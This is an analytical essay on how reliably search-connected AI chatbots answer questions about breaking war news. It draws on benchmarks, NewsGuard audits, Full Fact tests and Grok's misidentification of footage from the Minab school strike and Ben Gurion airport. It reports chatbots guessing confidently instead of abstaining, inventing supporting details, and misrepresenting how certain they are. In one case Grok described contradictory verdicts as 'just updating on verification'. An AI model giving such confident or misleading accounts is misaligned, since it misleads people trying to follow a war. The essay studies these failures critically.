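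The incentive is simple to work out. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both errors and "I don't know" earn 0, then a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. Guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence level $t$ and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

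$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should not.

An hour after a missile strike, a ministry might report 12 dead, a hospital 30 and a foreign broadcaster 45. If the model gives the ministry's figure a 40% chance of being right, "12 people died" scores 0.4 points on average under ordinary grading, and "nobody knows yet" scores 0. With the 3-point penalty, the first answer averages −1.4. But the model might give a 90% chance that at least ten people died, and that answer averages 0.6 even with the penalty. The penalty therefore favours a vaguer answer over both a precise guess and a refusal. In the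 same way, "shortly after two" can be better than "2:13", and "a senior officer" better than a name. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which means giving the most useful answer in which the model has at least the required confidence.

The scheme would put the required confidence, $t$, in the instructions, so a developer could set it higher for a military briefing than for a pub quiz. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The scheme still penalizes every error equally, although reporting the wrong general dead could do far more harm than getting a time wrong by ten minutes.

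Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. Searches are likely to fail in this way during much of the first day of a war. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that some questions have no available answer, however good the model or its search, and that a model can decline to answer them.

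The argument about grading is convincing on incentives but less conclusive about causes, because Kalai and colleagues did not train two copies of a model under the two scoring rules and compare them. Developers also have reasons beyond leaderboards to reduce false answers, such as customer complaints.

### Do models decline when they should?

Models can decline to answer, and they are more likely to do so when their confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how confident GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was in its answers and then gave it the option of abstaining. Over 1,000 trials, low confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor tested. This held even when the instructions set no confidence threshold.

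Newer models differ widely in how often they answer when they don't know. The blog Live in the Future reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-5.5 didn't know something, it usually answered anyway, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined to answer. All three models have since had successors, and the figures are second-hand, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in method. GPT-5.5 also had one of the highest scores for general ability in the same comparison, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at declining to answer.

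The wording of the question probably matters too. Models often refused to answer when Pęzik and colleagues told them not to speculate, but Wired gave no such instruction and presented the capture as an established fact in its question.

Better abstention would help a good deal with invented casualty figures, where a model's confidence should be low, but less with a denial like ChatGPT's. The training data consistently showed Maduro in power, so the model's confidence may have been well above 90%, and a penalty for errors would not have stopped it. A model's confidence has to fall as its training data ages. If a leader like Maduro has a 10% chance of losing power in any given year, the chance that he is still in office fifteen months after the cutoff is $0.9^{1.25}$, or about 88%, even if the model was certain at the start. That is already below a 90% threshold, without counting the strongest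 evidence, that someone has just asked why he was captured.

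## How accurate search-connected chatbots are on events hours old

Chatbots that search the web answer most questions about the day's news correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, ending six days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. One question was how soon, according to Donald Trump, the world would find out whether there would be a deal with Iran or military action. Gemini 3 Pro found the correct answer, about ten days. The attack came nine days after Trump's statement.

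### Two weeks of questions about the day's news

Each day the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models in the test, wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service. Each question gave the day's date and asked for a concrete detail, such as a figure, a name or a place. The four wrong options were often near misses, such as a slightly different number. All the models had web search on and answered the same questions at about the same time. The test produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers over the 14 days.

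Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. Accuracy has improved a lot since an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, in which the best systems with retrieval scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. GPT-5's score probably understates what OpenAI's models could do in February, because the company had released GPT-5.2 two months earlier. All six models now have successors.

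Real users don't get five options to choose from, so on 6 April the researchers ran one day's questions both with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70% without them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 22, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The language models that graded the free answers were instructed to mark "I could not find" as wrong, so the failures can include responses that gave no answer as well as false statements.

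The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an association of public broadcasters, had already found major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of chatbots' open-ended answers about the news. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Suzgun and colleagues tested newer versions and did not count sourcing towards accuracy, which may be why Gemini models did so well in their test.

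With search switched off, accuracy on the English questions dropped from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Blind guessing among five options would give 20%. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + 0.2(1-k)$, so a score of 57% means it could answer about 46% without guessing. That estimate may be a little high, since a model can also rule out obviously wrong options, but it is still a lot for news from after the training cutoff.

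This is because many of the questions weren't about new events. An article on a shooting in British Columbia led to a question about the province's rate of gun licences in 2023, and a retrospective on the television series *Dawson's Creek* led to one about its average audience. These facts were much older than the articles, which were only hours old. Search still added 31 to 46 points, so a large share of the questions did need fresh information, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how accurate chatbots are on events that are hours old.

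### Finding the wrong page

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant page, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but garbled the final answer | 9.2% |
| The model preferred its own reasoning to the evidence | 8.2% |
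| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two types, both retrieval failures, made up 71.5% of the errors. Models rarely misread the right page once they had it. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate. The search engine is not solely responsible for the retrieval failures, because the model writes the query and chooses which results to rely on.

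The researchers asked GPT-5 in Arabic how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods. BBC Arabic put the number at about 180,000. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, probably an earlier count, and chose 10,000 because 50,000 wasn't among the answer options. A chatbot could make the same mistake in a war, where counts of the dead and displaced also go out of date. The 1.8% figure for confused dates and outdated information is probably too low, since Suzgun and colleagues note that many errors of this sort are counted under pages with different details.

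Newer chatbots sometimes give outdated answers even weeks after an event. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes a test in which Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, but on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several models also gave the right answer to a question on some days and an outdated one on others.

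Search doesn't stop a model from filling gaps with invented detail. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the researchers asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. Gemini 3 Pro found that the shooting began at 13:20 and that the lockdown lasted more than two hours, and inferred that he had learned at 15:30. It gave four links with its answer, but none helped establish the time. The BBC reported that the councillor had heard nothing until after 17:00.

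Links are generally a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 included at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, yet Gemini 3 Pro was right much more often. A link is good evidence that the chatbot ran a search, but a reader has to open it to see whether it supports the answer.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. In one case, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English-language sources put the figure at 10 to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. The test checks answers against the BBC article, so it doesn't show which figure is correct. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site.

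French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish came within 2.4 points of English, so chatbots don't do much worse in every language other than English. Suzgun and colleagues think search engines index Hindi pages less well, but they acknowledge that BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder in any language, and that sending all their queries from US servers may have favoured English results. A better system can close most of the gap. Gemini 3 Flash got 90.0% in Hindi, more than GPT-5 got in English.

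The test included no questions in Persian, Hebrew or Spanish, the main local languages of the three crises. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes a Persian-language audit of six models on Iranian politics. The researchers had to redo it because they had reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to many companies' models, and had left the search settings at their defaults. For some models, such as DeepSeek and those of Mistral, OpenRouter had silently used an American search index called Exa. Such a test measures a model together with a particular search engine, and the score may not apply to the same model with a different one.

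### Questions with a false premise

For four days the researchers also made one detail in each English question false and added a sixth option, such as "none of the above", which was the correct answer. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, when in fact his father, the civil-rights leader, had died. GPT-5 gave the son's full name, picked the option closest to it and did not mention that the son is alive.

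Four models answered 100 such questions each. On ordinary questions from the same days, they had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Model | Chose the right option | Pointed out the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Guessing among six options would give about 17%, so GPT-5 did hardly better than chance.

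Suzgun and colleagues conclude that noticing a false premise and answering correctly are partly separate abilities. The numbers support this, since Grok 4 must have chosen the right option at least 11 times without pointing out the error, and Claude must have pointed out the error at least 32 times but still chosen a wrong option. Four models are too few to say how the two abilities relate in general.

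The scoring makes some of these failures look worse than they are. Another question was what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that corrected the attribution and then chose 53% would have misled nobody but received no credit. For someone following a war, the share of false premises that a chatbot points out is probably a more useful measure. GPT-5 also does badly on that measure, as it failed to point out 64% of them.

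These results seem to conflict with the test in which every chatbot recognized that Ukraine had not bombed the monastery in Kyiv. One likely reason is that Russian outlets had been spreading that story, so chatbots could find rebuttals online. The researchers had made up their false details, and nobody had published a correction. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a related study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. On the first morning of a war, no certified fact-checker has yet addressed most false claims.

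### Where few reliable pages exist

Using BBC stories makes a test like this easier for chatbots. Search engines index the BBC's pages well, its editors publish a fact only once they think it is settled, and many other outlets cover the same stories. Claude never cited the BBC, which restricts automated copying of its pages, but still got 90.4% of the questions right, so it must have found most of the answers elsewhere.

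That duplication makes the answer much easier to find. Suppose a search has a 40% chance of finding any one page with the answer. If six outlets have independently published it, the chance of finding at least one of their pages is $1 - 0.6^6$, or about 95%. During an internet blackout, residents can't post what they see, local news sites may be unreachable, and reporters struggle to send their stories. A model would then have far fewer chances to find the answer, even if the search engine worked as well as before.

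If an army keeps reporters out of a war zone, its own statements may be nearly the only information available, and hundreds of pages may repeat them. A chatbot can then find a relevant page and read it correctly but still give a false answer. None of the eight types of error covers this case, because the test treats the BBC article as the truth. The main test also had no questions whose correct answer was that nobody knew yet.

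Some direct evidence suggests that thin coverage makes answers worse. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. The chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and claims about the West 20%. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little local news from Taiwan, so Chinese state media dominate the search results.

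They also found that chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%). Asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of one. Asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

With only five claims about each region, one unusually convincing story could account for much of the difference between them. Each chatbot also answered just 20 questions per language, so the largest language gap, Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, amounts to three answers. Three of the chatbots did worse in English. But the overall direction is unsurprising, and a besieged city would probably be a harder subject than Taiwan, which has a large free press.

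### Tests that start from a false claim

Chatbots did much worse in NewsGuard's regular audits than on the BBC questions. For June 2025, the month of the twelve-day war, Talbot and Olson (2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*) asked 11 chatbots about false claims then spreading online. Of the 330 answers, 94 (28%) repeated false information, 38 (12%) were non-responses and 198 (60%) rebutted the claim. NewsGuard's reported "fail rate" of 40% includes both the false answers and the non-responses.

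The chatbots did worst on a claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. Social media users had shared a screenshot from a flight-tracking site showing a plane over Iran. The flights in question belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, which denied that any of its planes had entered Iranian airspace, and the tracking site's records supported the denial. Preferring well-known outlets, usually a sensible rule, would not have helped, because the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had carried the story.

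NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the share of chatbot answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, NewsGuard's combined fail rate, which also counts declining to answer, fell from 49% to 35% because the chatbots stopped declining. In the first hours of a war, "I can't confirm this" may be the best possible answer, so it makes little sense to count it the same as repeating a falsehood.

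The wording of the questions also has a large effect. NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question that asks whether it is true, a leading question that assumes it is, and a "malign" prompt that asks for something like a news story presenting it as fact. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tried all three on Mistral's chatbot with ten false claims about the Iran war from March 2026. In English, the chatbot repeated one claim in response to the neutral questions, six in response to the leading ones and eight in response to the malign ones. The headline figure of 50% combines all three types, but the rate for neutral questions alone was 10%.

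Malign prompts test whether a chatbot will help to write propaganda. For example, Le Chat wrote a convincing news story on request about Iran shooting down an American F-15, when Kuwait's air defences had shot down three by mistake. This is useful to know, but a chatbot could write such a story and still answer a plain question about the incident correctly. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends mixing the three types of prompt on the grounds that real people use chatbots in all three ways. However, the average gives each type equal weight, and surely people don't use them equally often.

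Even without the malign prompts, NewsGuard's audits and the BBC questions would measure different things. The BBC questions test whether a chatbot can find a detail in a true report, while NewsGuard's audits test whether it will reject a falsehood. A chatbot that called every surprising report false would do well on NewsGuard's questions and badly on questions about real surprises. ChatGPT's reply that Maduro's capture never happened would have counted as a correct rebuttal if the story had been false. A chatbot that accepted every page it found as true would have the opposite problem. The public's questions during a war include both true and false premises, in proportions nobody has measured, so we can't infer how often the answers will be wrong from either 95% accuracy or a 40% fail rate.

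NewsGuard's results are also a poor measure of progress over time. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that more than 28% of answers were false, about the same as in June 2025, although the models had improved since then. But NewsGuard chooses ten new claims for each audit, and each claim accounts for a tenth of the answers. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a fail rate of 25%, down from 40% in the month of the war. The drop is consistent with chatbots doing worse when a lot of news is breaking, though easier claims could also explain it.

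A test with a more realistic set of questions had better results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots rebutted the narratives about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel, they failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. For search engines, NPR counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the chatbots or the search engines.

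The remaining answers were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Some of the narratives were seven months old by July, so fact-checkers had had plenty of time to check them.

From February 2026, Full Fact staff asked several models neutral questions about false claims just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about images. Several models answered correctly once the fact check was online, often citing it, while others repeated the same mistake. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access rather than the ordinary chatbots, and Google added that its models in the test were out of date. These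 objections weaken the error count more than the before-and-after comparison, because Full Fact used the same kind of access both times.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually improves its reply. In the first hour of an attack, though, a second search may well return the same few pages.

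## Identifying war footage with chatbots

A chatbot can pass a written question about a war to a search engine almost unchanged, but with a video it first has to work out what the footage shows, and the caption may be false. Many people ask chatbots about war videos anyway. On the social network X, users can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies publicly, so other users can read and share the answer.

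### How a person verifies a clip

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A video soon spread showing a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) is an investigative journalist's account of checking the video.

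The journalist first looked for earlier copies of the video by running screenshots from several points in it through reverse image search. The search found no copies from before 28 February, so the video wasn't old footage with a new caption.

The next step was to find where the video was filmed. A source had said that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The journalist spent about half an hour following the road on maps and satellite images, looking for the trees and building outline seen in the video. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had matched the trees, the building and the kerb pattern, and two other researchers independently reached the same coordinates. The match is also good evidence that the video was not AI-generated, since a video generator is unlikely to reproduce the trees and kerb of a real street by chance.

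The time a clip was filmed is often harder to establish than the place. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (2025) describes a verification contest with 50 items, over 90% of them about attacks and explosions. The place was verifiable for 70% of the items and the time for only 30%. Even when a clip is fully verified, the main question can remain unanswered. The Minab video showed the aftermath but not the missile, so the journalist did not say who had fired it.

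### What a chatbot does instead

A chatbot usually has much less evidence to work with: a few still frames, the caption, the replies under the post and short extracts from search results. It may not even look for matching pictures. In 2025 the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photos by press photographers and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, most of the chatbots generated a text description of the photo and searched for that. Only GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search.

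Many photos fit the same description. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, because both had a partly collapsed ceiling.

Searching by description also favours old, well-documented events over new ones. Suppose the words "damaged school, smoke, crowd" match 2,000 web pages about an attack in 2014 and 20 about an attack this morning. A page picked at random from these would be about the old attack 99% of the time. A caption naming the right town should help, but false captions are common in wartime, so a model has some reason to discount it. "This is an old video" is therefore often a sensible guess, but identifying the particular old attack requires a matching frame from the old footage.

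Only 14 of the 280 answers in the Tow Center's test gave the right place, date and photographer. This standard is strict, since someone asking about a war rarely needs the photographer's name, but the chatbots also got many places and dates wrong. Given a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity identified a Spanish number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, searched for matching floods, and found the right city, day and photographer. Grok identified most of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and wrongly placed the photo in Venice.

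Chatbots can use visual clues to identify where a photo was taken. In 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on its own staff's holiday photos. Google's AI Mode was the only one to recognise the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk, according to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, GIJN's reprint of Bellingcat's report. GPT-5 did considerably worse than an older OpenAI model it had replaced. Most of the models also confidently named a wrong place at least once. Holiday photos are probably easier to identify than war footage, which tends to show rubble and smoke.

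### Three locations for one video

In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, a report for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chandra (2026) followed Grok's answers about a video of the Minab school, apparently the same clip that the journalist verified for New Lines Magazine. A user asked Grok for the precise time and location.

Grok replied that the video showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on the Army Public School in Peshawar, Pakistan, on 16 December 2014. That attack killed more than 140 people, most of them children, and news organisations around the world covered it. When another user asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC report, but the footage in it looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok answered that the crowds, the debris and a silver car all matched exactly, and that there had been no American or Israeli strike on an Iranian school.

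Its replies to other users placed the video in Kabul, where an attack on the Sayed al-Shuhada school killed dozens of girls in May 2021. This time the justification given was that only Iranian state media had reported the Minab strike. That would be a good reason to call the strike unconfirmed, but it doesn't show that the video came from Kabul.

Grok later told some users that the footage showed that day's bombing in Minab, citing the Spanish news agency EFE and the Iranian state broadcaster. All three answers came within about a day of each other. Chandra dates them to 1 March, but the posts embedded in the article are dated 28 February. When users accused it of lying, Grok described the change as "just updating on verification".

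Grok's third answer, Minab, was right. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to a location there, and the BBC verified clips of the aftermath. But readers could not have identified the right answer from Grok's tone, because it claimed a 100% match for Minab and an exact match for Peshawar. The sources it cited suggest that its answer changed because more outlets had reported the strike, not because it had compared the building with a satellite image.

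The video couldn't show who carried out the strike. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported in March that later analyses by Bellingcat, The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN had each found that the United States was probably responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. By late September, UN investigators had found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, but the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility and the Pentagon had not released its own report.

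Like the video, a photo of rows of small graves dug for the victims was misidentified. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026), a review by a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, found that Grok placed the graves in Jakarta and at other times explained the photo differently. Gemini reportedly misidentified it too. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that between them the two chatbots attributed the photo to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia, and that researchers used satellite images to confirm it showed Minab.

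Grok had made the same kind of mistake with photos from Gaza in 2025. The German broadcaster DW found that it had dated a picture of a girl begging for food to Iraq in 2014, and Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) reports that it said a picture of a starving girl had been taken in Yemen years earlier. Journalists noticed all these cases because the answers were wrong, so the cases can't show how often such mistakes happen. In each one, a recent event was mistaken for an older one.

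### Hundreds of answers about one airport

The largest study of a chatbot's answers about war footage is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The researchers collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. GPT-4.1 flagged nearly 130,000 of them as being about the conflict, including posts that referred to it indirectly, such as by mentioning Hezbollah. Almost half of the flagged posts dealt with misinformation and verification.

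The 130,000 posts show how heavily people relied on Grok in the first days of the war, but the researchers did not grade them for accuracy. Their evidence about errors comes from a few cases they examined closely.

The main example is an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion near Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it dared people to check it with Grok and tagged Grok himself, and Grok contradicted him. Users then tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times, sometimes confirming and denying the damage within the same minute. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok supported some of them with invented signs, such as "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

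At first, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and 34% confirmed damage at some airport. If the replies vary independently, someone who asks three times at the 34% rate has about a 71% chance ($1 - 0.66^3$) of getting at least one confirmation. The replies are public, so anyone who wants the video to be real can look for a confirming reply and share a screenshot of it.

Accurate news can make this worse. Grok also identified an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real, citing reports from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek. The reports were correct that Iranian missiles had hit the city, but they didn't mention the video. Treating news of an event as evidence that footage of it is real gives the right answer when the footage is genuine, and may be how Grok eventually gave the right answer about Minab.

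Grok was more consistent about a written claim. When a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, Grok wrote in more than 170 replies that it could not verify this.

The language of the question can also change the answer. In 2026 ASL19 examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. The English reply described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, while the Arabic reply linked it to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok partly guesses what a picture shows from the words of the question. Instead of "Is this real?", he suggests narrower requests, such as reading out any visible text or listing what is too blurry to identify. A person can then check those details elsewhere.

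### Genuine footage called fake, and fakes called genuine

Every chatbot in the Tow Center's test labeled at least one genuine news photo AI-generated, and one ChatGPT model mislabeled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press and that a thorough search had not found it. Failing to find a match is very weak evidence when the search is by description, because such a search doesn't reliably find matching pictures.

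Grok did no better than ChatGPT at identifying images of the fire in Glasgow. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok accepted a caption placing a video of the fire in Tel Aviv, but repeatedly labelled a genuine photo of the same fire as AI-generated.

False claims that an image is fake can spread as fast as fake images. In June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photo of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor. ChatGPT told some users that the photo was fake, and people then accused him of sharing a fake image. Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist whose team authenticated the photo, recounts this in Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). As fakes improve, people can more easily dismiss real evidence, a wider problem that researchers call the "liar's dividend".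 *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) gives the photo of the Minab graves as an example, because some Iranian opposition accounts abroad labelled it AI-generated as soon as it appeared.

Chatbots also miss fakes. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos of false stories for NewsGuard. They asked three chatbots two questions about each video, both with Sora's visible watermark and after removing it with a free tool.

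| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

As in NewsGuard's audits, failures include declining to answer. This has little effect on the results here, since the chatbots disclosed in only 2.5 to 13% of tests that they can't detect AI-generated content. An OpenAI spokesman confirmed that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. Gemini recognised all five images made with Google's own generator, which adds an invisible watermark, but that watermark can't help identify a video made with another company's tool.

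All of NewsGuard's videos were fake and all of the Tow Center's photos were genuine, so a good result on either test alone is weak evidence that a chatbot can tell real footage from fake. Software built only to detect AI images can also mislabel genuine ones. In spring 2026, NewsGuard ran 15 authentic photos related to the Iran war through five such detectors, which labeled the photos AI-generated 13% of the time. One detector made six of the ten errors, mislabeling 40% of the photos. The other four were wrong about 7% of the time.

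When NPR asked about one image in June 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly replied that it did not come from the Israel-Iran war, but then attributed it to other military operations. Claude replied that it couldn't authenticate the image, which was less impressive but gave the user no false information.

### Whether fact checks repair the answers

Full Fact asked chatbots the same question before and after publishing each fact check, and the results suggest that they usually stop making a mistake once the fact check is published. Full Fact lists 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some entries name several models, so counted by model there were 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after. Six of the seven repeated an earlier mistake. In the other, a new error, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied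 that he was the mayor.

Assuming staff asked every question again and listed every repeated mistake, 54 of the 60 wrong answers (90%) were not repeated. The fact checks don't explain all of that improvement, because some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, as Grok's did about the airport. Full Fact also had no comparison group of claims that it left unchecked. But several of the corrected answers cited its articles, which is fairly direct evidence that the fact checks had an effect.

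Most of the persistent mistakes involved pictures or video. Grok still labeled a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still labeled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

Full Fact did not publish how many questions it asked, so the figure of 39 can't be turned into an error rate. If five models each answered questions about 40 claims, 60 wrong answers out of 200 would be an error rate of 30%, but with 400 claims it would be 3%. Grok gave 23 of the 60 wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave seven, but that comparison is fair only if both answered the same questions.

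OpenAI also objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. A model given only a link may be judging a caption without seeing the picture. This is a serious objection to the error count, though ordinary users paste links too. Google's reply is weaker. After Full Fact got in touch, Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini consistently debunked them, but by then the fact checks were available online.

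A chatbot's answers can improve almost immediately once a correction appears in a source it checks. X lets volunteers attach corrections called Community Notes to posts, and one appeared under the airport video by 2:39 pm. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though some of its replies still treated the video as real.

Writing and approving the correction takes much longer. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question, and only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts had a note on display when the researchers checked months later. Only 55 posts, about one in 530, had a note before the first user asked, so Grok has no human correction to cite for nearly everyone who asks in the first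 minutes.

Community Notes also don't help much with genuine footage. X lets volunteers write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but never displays those notes under the post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts to be true. Even if that figure is far off, a large share of the people asking were looking at something real, like the people who asked about the school in Minab.

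## Weighing partial and conflicting reports of a war

A chatbot that finds relevant pages still has to judge how much they prove. In the first hours of a war, one outlet may report a strike, four others may repeat it, and a ministry may deny it. The strength of the evidence for the strike depends mostly on where each outlet got its information.

### Five reports, or one report five times

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a missile has hit a certain airport, and that a report of a hit is four times as likely to appear if there was one as if there wasn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four:

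$$\text{odds after } n \text{ reports} = \text{odds before} \times 4^{n}$$

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. One report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Five independent reports raise them to 1,024 to 19, or about 98%. But suppose four of the five outlets copied the first. They would have done so whether or not the story was true, so their reports add no information about the airport, and the probability is still about 17%.

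Circular reporting misleads people who count outlets, leaving them almost certain of a story that is probably false. Professionals fall for it too. In 2002, forged documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger gained credibility as intelligence agencies passed the same claim around.

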